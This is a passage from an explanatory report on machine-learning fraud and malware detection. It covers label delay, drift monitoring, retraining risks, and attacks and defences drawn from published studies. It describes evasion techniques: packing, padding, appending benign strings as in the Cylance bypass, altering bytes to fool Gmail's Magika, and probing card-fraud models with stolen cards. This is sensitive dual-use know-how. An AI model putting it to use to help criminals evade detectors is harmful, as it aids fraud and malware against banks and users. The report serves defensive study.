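The labels that arrive early are not typical. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and its investigators can check 200 of them. They check the 200 that the model scores highest and label them within a day or so. Labels for the other 999,800 depend on customers' complaints and arrive weeks later. The recent examples available for training the next model are therefore all payments that the current model scored as suspicious. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) calls this the alert-feedback interaction. In tests on more than 75 million payments, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got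 better results by training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the late ones, then combining the two scores, than by pooling all the labels.

Declined payments are harder to learn from because the bank never finds out whether they were fraudulent. For example, thieves might start buying gift cards at a particular shop, and the bank's model might learn to decline those purchases. A few months later, the only gift-card purchases with known outcomes would be those the model approved, and nearly all of those would be honest. If the bank retrains on them, the new model may rate gift cards at that shop as safe, and the thieves could return.

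The benchmark in *SR-Fraud* shows how missing labels limit what a test can measure. It contains 16,140 payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, 813 of them fraudulent. Coinbase's existing screening had allowed every payment in the benchmark, so it leaves out the fraud that the screening stopped and the honest customers it refused. The researchers kept every confirmed fraud that got through but only a sample of the honest payments, which raised the share of fraud to 5.04%. Company policy prevents them from publishing the true share.

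Sampling the honest payments doesn't affect recall, since all the fraud is still there, but it greatly raises precision. *SR-Fraud* gives only differences from a baseline, so the following figures are partly invented. If half of the 982 payments that its full system blocked were fraud, its recall would be 60% and it would have blocked 3.2% of the honest payments. If only 0.6% of payments were fraud, as in the researchers' training data, those two rates would give a precision of about 10% instead of 50%.

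### Better tests

Testing a detector only on samples newer than its training data removes the most obvious problem and needs no extra computing, but it requires reliable dates, which are often missing. Ceschin and colleagues point out that Drebin's public dataset does not record when each malicious app appeared, so its users cannot rule out training on samples newer than the ones they test on. Researchers often date a file by the day it first reached VirusTotal, though it may have been circulating for months by then.

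The test should also hold back labels for as long as they would take to arrive in real use. *SR-Fraud* does this by replaying nine weeks of payments in order, with each week's decisions using only outcomes from at least two weeks earlier. The eighth week included a coordinated attack of 206 small frauds. The researchers compared three systems that each blocked the same number of payments over the nine weeks. A boosted-tree model retrained every month caught 10 percentage points more of the attack than one never retrained. *SR-Fraud*'s system, in which a language model compares each payment with the customer's recent history, caught 35 points more. No system could have learned from labelled examples of the attack, because the first labels became available after the test ended.

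Over the whole nine weeks, the language-model system's recall was only 3.7 points higher than that of the monthly-retrained trees, and the difference could be due to chance. Its advantage was therefore mostly in catching a new attack, and a random split would have hidden this by putting examples of the attack in the trees' training data.

### Monitoring without labels

During the blind period, an operator can watch for signs that something has changed. Many financial firms use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of payments in each band of scores with the share in an earlier period:

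PSI = the sum, over all bands, of (share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

Suppose 90% of payments used to have low scores, 8% medium and 2% high, and the shares are now 80%, 14% and 6%. These changes add 0.012, 0.034 and 0.044 to the PSI, for a total of 0.09. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual level for raising an alarm. The share of high-scoring payments has tripled, which would overwhelm a team of investigators, yet the PSI is less than half the alarm level. Fraud is so rare that even a large increase barely changes the overall distribution.

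Another method estimates the detector's performance from its scores. If 100 declined payments have an average fraud probability of 40%, about 40 of them should be fraud. The estimate is good only while the scores are calibrated, and drift spoils calibration. Solozobov notes that this method usually overestimates performance after the link between inputs and fraud has changed.

Operators can also estimate the total number of disputes from the early ones. If 40% of disputes normally arrive within two weeks, and a bank has received 200 about one day's payments after two weeks, it can expect about 500 in all. This method picks up new kinds of fraud that the others miss, as long as customers keep reporting at the same speed.

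Solozobov tested the monitors that need no labels on 590,540 online payments from a public dataset. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and then altered the data for the following five months. When he added noise to three of the features, the monitors detected the change in every month. When he left the features alone and relabelled more and more of the fraud as legitimate, the monitors gave the same readings as on the unaltered data, although the fraud rate had dropped to 0.2% by the last month.

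This result was inevitable because the monitors use only the features and the scores, which hadn't changed. It still fairly represents the worst case, in which a thief's payments look just like the victim's own and these monitors can't detect them.

Monitoring can also produce false alarms. Azizi and colleagues built a drift detector that flags a connection if any of its features is unusual for the device type the classifier assigned. Without updates, it flagged 77% of the connections that the classifier got wrong, but also about half of those it got right. Most of the devices' new behavior did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

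### Letting some suspicious payments through

Approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline helps a bank count its false declines and gives it labels for training the next model.

With the middle threshold from the last section's table, a bank would decline 2,772 of every million payments, and 1,275 of those would be fraud. The table shows what it would cost to approve a random share of the declined payments, assuming a loss of €95 per fraud.

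| Share approved | Payments approved | Frauds among them | Loss | Margin of error for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 13 | About €1,200 | ±18 points |
| 5% | 139 | 64 | About €6,100 | ±8 points |

With the smaller sample, the bank could hardly tell a precision of 46% from one of 30%. A larger bank can approve a smaller share of the payments it would otherwise decline, since it has more of them to choose from. When a bank retrains on a 5% sample, it should count each sampled payment 20 times, because each one also represents 19 others that it declined.

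The bank has to pay for the fraud it lets through. On cards it can refund the victim, but on an instant system such as Pix the money is usually gone within minutes, so it is much harder to justify deliberately approving a suspicious transfer to find out whether it is fraud. *SR-Fraud* avoids that loss by looking at settled payments that its system scored as slightly less risky than the ones it blocked, and assuming that the blocked ones were similar. This assumption is weakest for the blocked payments with the highest risk scores.

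### Retraining

The usual response to drift is to retrain on recent data, and most of the work is in labelling that data. When Azizi and colleagues labelled all the traffic every week and retrained their device classifier on it, the decline in its performance almost disappeared, but this took about 33,000 labels a week. They then tried labelling less.

| Traffic they labelled | Share of all traffic | Average F1 score |
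|---|---|---|
| Whatever the drift detector flagged | 2.66% | 0.917 |
| A random sample, as large as the number flagged | 10.15% | 0.965 |
| A random 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| The 0.1% with the lowest confidence | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| A random sample of up to 0.1%, larger when there was more drift | 0.083% | 0.893 |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that a drift detector is good for deciding how many connections to label but not which ones. Random choice did better in the first two rows, but the random sample ended up with almost four times as many labels. It also did slightly better in the two rows with exactly 0.1% labelled, which are a fairer test. The connections the detector flagged were too alike, so the retrained classifier missed other ways in which the devices had changed.

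A tenth of a percent is about 33 connections a week, fewer than two for each type of device. Even this small number helps, which is good news for operators. But in the laboratory the researchers knew which device had sent each connection, while an internet provider would have to ask its customers.

Operators can also retrain less often. In the malware experiment by Berruz Chungata and colleagues, the neural network kept 95% accuracy when it was retrained only after a drift detector detected a change, compared with 97% when it was retrained on every batch. They trained 58% fewer models this way, which took less computation, but each retraining still needed labels.

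### Why updates are risky

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces. It may no longer detect older attacks that are missing from the recent data, or it may have learned from labels that later turn out to be wrong. Its scores may also run higher or lower than before, so a bank that keeps the old threshold could decline ten times as many payments. Someone has to check for these problems before release, and the old model stays in use until the checks are done.

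The CrowdStrike outage shows what can happen when an update goes to everyone at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent Windows computers running its Falcon software a small file that told the software which behaviour to look for. The file used 21 input values, but the installed program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have. Because the program ran inside the core of the operating system, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop work, and technicians had to repair many computers by hand.

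The damage came from a faulty file of detection rules, not from a classifier's mistake. CrowdStrike's own checks had passed the file, and the fault would have done far less damage if the company had sent the file to a few machines first. Security companies have a reason to hurry, since each hour of delay leaves customers exposed to new attacks, and they may regard a file of detection rules as less dangerous than a new version of the program. CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such files in stages.

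In a staged release, the operator sends an update to perhaps 1% of devices, watches them for a few hours, and then gradually widens the release. If the July file had gone to only 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A faulty update can still crash the machines in the first stage, and customers in the last stage wait longest for protection.

Staged release works well for faults that show up quickly, such as crashes or a jump in declined payments. It is much less useful when a fraud model starts to miss fraud, because complaints from the first few hours provide almost no evidence of missed fraud. In its experiment, Ant International dealt with this by having the new model score payments for eight weeks before any of its scores took effect. A payment company that does this can compare the old and new models on the same payments once disputes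 arrive, though it learns nothing about the payments the old model declined.

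## How do malware authors get past a detector, and what stops them?

Most of the changes described in the last section would have happened even if nobody had been trying to fool the detector. Malware authors also deliberately alter their programs so that a deployed classifier labels them harmless. Researchers call this evasion. The altered program still has to infect devices and do its job, which limits what its author can change.

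### Programs that must still run

A classifier receives a file as a list of numbers, and many laboratory attacks change those numbers directly. Suppose a detector for router malware counts the loops in a program, and a calculation shows that a file with 40 loops would pass if it had 31. The malware author can't edit that count directly. Removing nine loops means rewriting the code, which will change other features too and may break the part that scans for new victims.

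Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate attacks on the numbers from attacks on the real object. There is usually no way to work backwards from a wanted list of numbers to a program that has them. They set out four constraints that an attack on a real program has to meet:

- Available transformations: the attacker needs changes that software can make automatically. Adding code is usually safer than removing it, because the malware may depend on the removed part.
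- Preserved semantics: the altered program must do the same harmful things. No general method can prove that two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues rely on tests.
- Plausibility: the program must look ordinary to an analyst who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes must survive any clean-up before classification, such as a tool that deletes code that never runs.

An attack that meets all four conditions is feasible. Pierazzi and colleagues found that several earlier attacks on malware detectors did not meet them. One attack added permissions to an Android app that the app never used. The app still worked, but a filter that removes unused permissions would undo the attack. Payment records have their own constraints, but they don't have to run as programs do.

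Their own attack cuts working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplants them into malware. Each piece brings along features that the attacker didn't choose, so the attack must also account for their effect on the score. In tests on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded both Drebin, the detector from the last section, and a version of Drebin hardened against such attacks. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average. The constraints rule out many theoretical attacks, but they still left a determined attacker plenty of options on Android.

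### Packing, stripping and padding IoT malware

Much simpler changes can also work. Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings*, tried three of them on 3,000 samples of IoT malware from the Mirai, Gafgyt and Tsunami families and 2,295 harmless programs:

- Packing compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself in memory when it starts.
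- Stripping removes function names and debugging information that the program doesn't need to run.
- Padding adds bytes to the end of the file. Here it doubled the file's size.

They tested nine ways of representing a program, including the picture, string and control-flow-graph methods described earlier, each with three learning algorithms. On unaltered files, eight of the nine reached at least 99% accuracy with their best algorithm, and the ninth reached 92%.

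Packing weakened the detectors most. The table shows four of them. Two of the four use logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score.

| Detector | Harmless files flagged, unpacked | Harmless files flagged, packed | Malware caught, unpacked | Malware caught, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings, random forest | 1.3% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
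| File sections, logistic regression | 0% | 0% | 100% | 34.7% |
| Graph measurements, random forest | 0.5% | 0.4% | 99.0% | 88.8% |
| Byte frequencies, logistic regression | 2.0% | 2.4% | 99.7% | 86.2% |

The string detector looks perfect when judged only on packed malware because it flagged almost every packed file, harmless or not. Most of the other detectors did the same. The researchers had compiled the harmless programs themselves from source code on GitHub, so the training data probably contained few or no packed harmless files.

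Flagging every packed file is a poor way to detect malware because honest developers also pack programs, for example to save space. Suppose 100 of 100,000 files are malicious, and that half of the malware and 2% of the harmless files are packed. A rule against packing would catch 50 malicious files and flag 1,998 harmless ones, a precision of 2.4%. Attackers can also evade the rule. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) notes that malware authors often customise their packers, which makes the packing harder to recognise.

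Stripping did much less and left most detectors unaffected, although Abusnaina and colleagues list it in their abstract among the changes that significantly reduce accuracy. Padding affected only the picture-based detectors, whose accuracy fell to between 64% and 73%. The other detectors worked from the disassembled program, which extra bytes at the end don't change.

Commercial products had more trouble with padding. Abusnaina and colleagues sent the files to 64 antivirus engines through VirusTotal. One engine caught 99.5% of the original malware but only 35% after packing and 37% after padding. Another fell from 81% to 4% after padding. Some engines caught nearly everything in every form. Padding lowered the detection rates of more than half of the engines, presumably because they match patterns in the raw file.

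Unlike the research models, nearly all the engines did not flag harmless packed files. Their mistake was generally to let packed malware through. VirusTotal asks researchers not to use its service to rank products, so these results are better evidence that the weakness was common than that any particular product was bad.

### Newer detectors, similar weaknesses

These tests are five years old, and detectors have changed since. Some newer systems monitor a device's power consumption instead of examining the file, on the theory that scanning or flooding uses energy in a recognisable pattern. *Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection* (2026) describes an attack in which the malware runs extra instructions solely to make its power use resemble harmless activity. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against most of the six kinds of neural network tested.

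Padding also still works against some new designs. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), researchers tested three detectors by adding harmless padding equal to 25% of the material the model reads about each file. One detector's recall on 111 malware files fell from 88% to 50%, and the most robust detector's fell from 91% to 63%. With only 5% padding, the most robust detector still caught 86% of the malware, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

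An attacker can also target a less protected part of a larger system. Gmail runs its most thorough malware scanners on only some attachments. After a quick check for known malware, a neural network called Magika identifies the file type, and Gmail uses the result to choose a specialised scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika rather than the scanners. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, and changing 13 of them made it misidentify the file type 90% of the time. The files kept their format and function, and the seven formats tested included ELF, the usual format for IoT malware.

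The 90% success rate is against Magika alone. To show that the attack could also work against Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues sent one malicious PDF to an account they controlled. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus products already missed, and they removed its file extension because Gmail also uses extensions to choose a scanner. The attack was easier because Google had published Magika and Gmail was running the same version.

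### What criminals actually do

Researchers carried out nearly all of these attacks, and many of the attacks used gradients, which show how each small change to the input would move the classifier's score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents for criminals who use gradients and found no case. They then studied data from a security company's phishing detector, a neural network that looks for web pages made to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data, and the ones the researchers examined more closely used simple, decades-old tricks.

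However, Apruzzese and colleagues could not have found a page that fooled the detector completely, because it would have received a confident "harmless" score and would not have been among the 9,000. They acknowledge that they can't prove no attacker uses gradients. Their cases also concern phishing and spam, not malware. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similar view, arguing that outsiders can neither see a deployed model's gradients nor easily query it.

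The economic argument seems stronger to me than the absence of known cases. A malware author needs only a change that works, not the smallest one, and can often find it by trial and error. Abusnaina and colleagues note that malware developers already run their files through online scanners before starting a campaign. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed the fewest attempts, 320, but submitted last. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. The faster method may well be better for a criminal with a campaign to launch.

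In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found a simple way to bypass Cylance's commercial antivirus program, which was built around a neural network. They found that the program was strongly biased in favour of a particular computer game, and that adding strings from a selected list to the end of a malicious file could make the program treat the file as harmless. According to their account in the AI Incident Database, this worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

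CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability notice, reports a success rate of about 85% for the bypass, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker would need only a couple of attempts on average. The notice warned that unskilled attackers could use the method because it doesn't require rewriting the malware, but it reports no criminal use. Cylance released a fix three days after the researchers went public.

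Operators of IoT botnets can get past some detectors through three habits that require no knowledge of machine learning. The first is frequent recompiling. They already build a separate copy for each type of processor, so another build takes almost no extra work. A new copy has a different digital fingerprint, and different compiler settings also change its instruction counts. But the bot behaves as before, so a gateway that watches for scanning would still catch it.

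The second is moving the control server, which defeats a list of blocked addresses until somebody updates it. The third is sending commands over ordinary encrypted web connections, like those a camera uses to reach its manufacturer. A few short messages hidden this way are hard to spot.

A bot has more trouble hiding its attacks and its search for victims. The provider from earlier, which samples one packet in 1,000, could easily spot a bot that sends 100 probes a second. If the bot slowed to one probe every ten seconds, the provider would sample one probe about every three hours, far too few to stand out, but the bot would also find new victims 1,000 times more slowly. A bot can't hide a flood this way, which may be part of the appeal of Evooo1Bot's other business, relaying other people's traffic.

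### Malware written with AI

A language model could make new variants even easier to produce, but good measurements are scarce. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026), a survey, reproduces figures from the market-research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that put the share of malware made with AI's help at 2% in 2021, 15% in 2023 and a projected 50% in 2025. These are estimates, and such cases seem very hard to count because an analyst who has only the compiled program usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote the source code.

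Attackers have used malware that gets its commands from a language model in a few documented cases. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, a Windows program that asked a language model hosted online to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. A scanner therefore couldn't find those commands in the file, although the requests to the model were visible on the network. This shows that attackers have tried the technique, but not that it is common or that it defeats detectors.

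The other evidence comes from tests. *MalGEN* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 wrote 400 malware variants, only 211 of which compiled into working programs. Some small changes still helped the variants evade detection. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the failure rate is a poor guide to what current models can do. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to rewrite ten known Windows malware programs, ranging from 230 to about 8,000 lines of source code. One of its research questions was how much human effort the rewriting took, including dealing with the model's errors.

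The main obstacle for malware authors may be the effort of building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a remark that this is the hard part for a criminal, while calculating an evasion is easy. A language model that rewrites code reliably could reduce that effort. It would first hurt detectors that match known files or strings, and would make little difference to detectors that watch for scanning.

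### Training on altered malware

The most direct defence is adversarial training, one of the controls that Taddeo and colleagues recommended. For malware, this means adding altered malware files to the training data, labelled as malicious. The files should be ones an attacker could make, because a model trained on feature values that no real program could have learns to resist attacks that nobody can carry out. Making realistic files takes computing time. At three minutes each, 10,000 files would occupy one machine for about three weeks.

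Adversarial training mostly protects a detector against the kinds of change included in its training data, so a detector trained on padded files may still miss packed ones. Nasr and colleagues note that it can also significantly affect accuracy.

ERDALT, a method from *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025), uses examples of attacks to learn which features an attacker can swap for one another. For example, Windows programs can open a file with either of two nearly identical functions. Replacing one with the other lowers the count of the first and raises the count of the second, but their sum stays the same, so ERDALT can learn to use the sum. Its protection depends on whether the attack examples included the relevant kinds of change.

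### Detectors that harmless additions can't fool

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces the trick used against Cylance back more than twenty years, to spammers who could get past filters by adding words common in legitimate email. The trick works on any detector that lets harmless content count in a file's favour.

Suppose a detector for phone apps gives 3 points for secretly sending text messages and 2 points for hiding the app's icon, and subtracts half a point for each string typical of harmless apps. It flags any app that scores 3 or more. A malicious app that does both scores 5, but adding five of those strings lowers its score to 2.5, so it passes.

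A monotonic classifier prevents this by never letting an added feature lower the score. In the example, the harmless strings could count for zero but not for less than zero, so the malicious app would still score 5. If S is the set of features in the malware, o is whatever the attacker adds, and f is the score, the rule is:

f(S with o added) ≥ f(S)

The drawback is that harmless content can't lower a legitimate app's score either. A parental-control app that sends text messages and hides its icon would also score 5, whatever else it contained. To avoid flagging such apps, the operator must raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more malware. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector whose detection rate was about 13% lower as a result.

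They designed their own detector, MalSets, to avoid most of that loss. It converts the name of each feature into numbers with a general-purpose text encoder, and a small neural network turns those numbers into scores on many scales. MalSets keeps only the highest score from any feature on each scale, then adds these scores up using weights that can't be negative. Adding harmless features therefore can't lower the result.

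The text encoder accepts any text, so MalSets can also use strings that weren't in its training data. Most detectors of this type ignore any feature that wasn't on a list fixed during training. In the data Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year.

MalSets was trained on apps from 2021, updated every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Five kinds of attacker, from one making random additions to one with full knowledge of the model, could each add at most 100 pieces of harmless code to an app. None got a detected app past MalSets. This follows from the rule above, so the more informative result is that MalSets also performed on par with the leading detectors when nobody was attacking.

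The test may be flawed because the main version uses an OpenAI text encoder that is newer than the start of the test period, so the encoder may have learned from text about apps that didn't exist in 2021. Herzog and colleagues sensibly compared it with three encoders that are older than the dataset.

A monotonic detector guarantees only that adding features to a file won't lower its malware score. An attacker can still lower the score by hiding features, as packing does and as Evooo1Bot does by encrypting its strings. A monotonic detector would be a good defense against the Cylance bypass but would do little about the packed IoT malware in the 2021 test.

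Gimenez and colleagues prove more generally that any detector that keeps flagging malware after every change an attacker can make can be rewritten as a monotonic detector working on suitably processed features. The proof constructs those features from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so it doesn't provide a way to find one.

### Certified smoothing

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that changes below a certain size cannot alter the verdict. One such method, smoothing, classifies many partial or randomly altered versions of a file and takes a vote. Suppose a detector divides a file into 20 blocks, judges each separately, and finds 15 malicious. An attacker who rewrites any four blocks can change at most four votes, which still leaves a majority of at least 11 to 9, so the verdict stays the same.

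Smoothing makes the detector less accurate because each vote uses only part of the file or a damaged copy of it. Gimenez and colleagues report that an existing smoothing method for Windows malware significantly lowered accuracy.

They also object that a limit on the size of the change doesn't suit malware. Changes to a photograph must be small or people will notice them, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so a malware author can change as many as possible without breaking the program. If the attacker in the example appended 11 harmless blocks and the vote counted all blocks equally, the malicious blocks would be outvoted 16 to 15. The padding in the 2021 test would have added 20 blocks.

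### Features that are expensive to change

The remaining approach is to use only features that attackers can't easily alter. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 for Windows programs, such as the number of imported functions, which is hard to reduce without the source code. They also included signs of tampering, such as a removed digital signature. Common feature sets have thousands, so a detector limited to 40 has much less information. Gimenez and colleagues doubt this approach is enough on its own, because attackers can inflate almost any feature by adding useless content. They therefore combine the 40 features with a monotonic classifier, so inflating them doesn't help attackers.

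The assumption about source code is reasonable for criminals who rent finished malware, but not for IoT malware, because anyone can download Mirai's source code and remove whatever a detector looks for. Features tied to the malware's purpose, such as how many unfamiliar addresses a camera contacts, are a better choice for IoT detectors because changing them makes the botnet less effective.

### What companies have deployed

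After the 2019 bypass, Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. The CERT Coordination Center thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It advised security companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and customers to scan files at more than one point, such as in email and on the computer.

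Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers. The first layers stop bulk attacks with little computation, and only a few cases reach the neural networks in the last layer. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it was using monotonic classifiers in its Defender antivirus software.

Google deployed the defence that Nasr and colleagues developed for Magika. Retraining the model and keeping the new version private wasn't enough. Attackers who trained one similar model could still fool it 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, and training several such models brought their success rate close to that of a direct attack. With the final defence, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. That figure assumes the attacker can't obtain the deployed model and works on imitations of it. An attacker could also send altered files through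 Gmail and learn from which ones arrive, which the 20% doesn't cover.

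## How do fraudsters get past a fraud model, and what stops them?

Unlike a malware author, a thief with a stolen card doesn't have to keep a program working. But he supplies much less of the classifier's input than a malware author, who writes the whole file, because many of the numbers a bank uses to judge a payment come from its own records.

### What the fraudster controls

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, sort the fields of a card payment by what the fraudster can do with them. For a thief buying headphones with someone else's card, the division looks roughly like this:

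| The thief | Fields |
|---|---|
| Chooses | Amount, shop, time and, within limits, the device and delivery address |
| Knows but cannot change | Card number, card brand, country of the issuing bank |
| Cannot normally see | The cardholder's past spending, the shop's recent payments, internal risk scores |

A fraudster can buy another phone or make a computer pass for one, but he can't pay from the cardholder's own phone unless he has stolen it or infected it with malware. He can type any delivery address, but he has to be able to collect the parcel.

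Features built from past payments give fraudsters the most trouble. Carminati, Santini and colleagues point out in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020) that a customer can submit only a raw payment, while standard attack algorithms change the features computed from payments. As with malware, the algorithms may produce a combination of features that could not occur in reality. For example, an algorithm might set the payment to €500 and the day's total to €300, though the total includes the payment.

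*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on this kind of data, where each case is a row of named fields. It describes three kinds of rule that an altered row must follow. Some fields, such as date of birth, can't change. Every field must hold an allowed value, so a card can be a Visa or a Mastercard but not a mixture of the two. Related fields must also agree, as when total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

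Fraudsters, like malware authors, rarely have to hide their changes from people. As Lunghi and colleagues note, a payment that would look bizarre to an investigator still succeeds if it passes the automatic checks.

### Learning from approvals and refusals

Each approval or refusal also gives the thief information. Many laboratory attacks test a classifier with a long series of inputs before the real attack, but a card thief has no separate trial stage and may lose the use of a card after a refusal. He therefore has to divide a limited supply of cards between finding out what works and using it.

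Suppose a fraudster has 100 cards and five ways of using them, each a different mix of shop, amount and hour. One way succeeds 60% of the time and the other four succeed 10% of the time. If he spreads the cards evenly, he can expect 20 successes. If he tries each way on four cards and uses the one that worked most often for the remaining 80, he can expect 52, provided he has picked the way that succeeds 60% of the time.

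If the bank closes that gap after his first 40 cards, he can expect only 16 successes before he has to start again. If it instead used a better model that cut the 60% to 40% but left the gap open, he could still expect about 35. In this example, a fast response helps the bank more than a moderately better model.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that researchers developed most attacks against static systems, while many real systems, including bank fraud detection, work on a continuous stream of data. Frequent model updates can make a thief's knowledge out of date. However, retraining has to wait for labels, so the bank may have to rely on hand-written rules against a quick attack.

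Card testing is a common way of learning from the answers. Criminals who have bought or guessed many card numbers make many small payments to find the cards that still work. Each payment looks harmless on its own, so the fraud is easier to spot by counting attempts across cards, for example from one device or at one shop, since an honest customer rarely tries a dozen cards in ten minutes.

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used payment records from Ant International to study how fraudsters react to refusals. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Here the behaviour is a sequence of payments, each with a card, a device, an amount, a waiting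 time and an outcome.

Their reward is a weighted sum of features that people can read, such as "switched card but kept the device after a refusal". The training works roughly as follows:

1. A program learns to imitate real fraud sequences, with every weight set to zero.
2. It continues real sequences from their opening payments, with a simulated payment system approving or refusing each new attempt.
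3. The researchers' algorithm compares the average features of the real and generated sequences. It raises the weight of anything real fraudsters do more often, and lowers the weight of anything they do less often.
4. The program learns to earn the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

In one real case, the weights highlighted a run of rapid attempts across several cards, all for the same amount, followed by more attempts at a lower fixed amount. This pattern resembles card testing, although the fraudster may also have been looking for an amount the system would accept. He and colleagues turned the pattern into a rule that requires the amount to drop by at least 20% and every attempt before the last to fail. The rule matched 35 of 885 sequences that ended in fraud (3.95%) and 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.25%).

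The pattern was therefore about 16 times as common before fraud, but on its own it would be a poor reason to refuse a payment. If one sequence in 200 ended in fraud, only about 7% of the matches would be fraudulent. The estimate is also rough because it depends on four legitimate matches. The pattern makes more sense as one feature among many, or as a hint to an analyst.

He and colleagues also used the program to generate extra fraud sequences for training detectors. In a 30-day live test of two of Ant International's detectors, the share of all fraud found in the 2% of payments scored highest rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments, worth $9,738 in total, or about $25 each.

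Tests on past data were less consistent. The extra sequences did not help a boosted-tree model catch more fraud in its top 2%, and simply repeating real fraud examples worked better. On a public dataset with no record of approvals or refusals, adding the sequences lowered this measure for all four detectors tested. He and colleagues partly blame the dataset's short payment histories. The drop would also be expected if the sequences are useful because of the fraudster's reactions, which that dataset could not show.

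### How much does the attacker know?

Laboratory attacks on fraud models rest on very different assumptions, which matter more than the reported success rates. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, built a tool that disguises fraudulent payments to avoid detection, and tested it on data from one of Italy's largest banks.

The 2020 study developed the idea further for online bank transfers. The attacker trains an imitation of a fraud detector. He then drafts a transfer, works out its features from the victim's recent history, and runs it through the imitation. If the imitation flags the transfer, he drafts another. Carminati, Santini and colleagues gave the attacker four levels of knowledge, from knowing nothing about the bank's detector to knowing everything, including its training data and internal settings.

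Between 60% and 100% of the frauds evaded detection, depending on the detector. Giving the attacker more knowledge made little difference until the attacker knew everything. Keeping a model secret therefore protects a bank less than one might expect, because a criminal can practise on an old leaked dataset or one from another bank.

At every level, however, the attacker had at least a month of the victim's transactions. To get them, he would need to infect the victim's device or trick the victim into giving up the login details, which is much harder to do on a large scale than buying stolen card numbers. The results are therefore a good reason to worry about account takeover but little evidence about ordinary card theft. The bank's data contained only legitimate transfers, so the researchers added invented frauds, designed with banking experts, to train the detectors. Detectors trained on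 real fraud might do better or worse.

FRAUD-RLA drops the assumption that the attacker knows the cardholder's past payments. Its attacker knows in general how the bank builds its features, but not the model's weights. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that most fraudsters seem not to consider the cardholder's behaviour before their first fraud with a new stolen card.

For each card, the attack program reads the fixed fields and chooses an average and a spread for every field it controls. It draws a payment at random from that range, submits it, and receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if the bank blocks it. It shifts towards the choices that worked. The spread is wide while the program is exploring and narrow once it has settled on a pattern. Lunghi and colleagues report that the attack was effective against two detection systems on three datasets.

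Their setup is more realistic about what a card thief can see, but it simplifies the thief's problem. An approved payment of €1 earns the same reward as one of €1,000, so the program might learn to make payments too small to be worth stealing. The setup also treats each payment as separate. A real thief who uses one card three times changes the card's history, which may make the third payment look more suspicious than the first.

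*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much stronger attacker, who has full access to a logistic regression model trained on the public card data mentioned earlier and changes every field by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the fraud score. The model's recall fell from 92% to 56%. A random forest trained on the same data also missed 34 of the 36 altered frauds tried on it.

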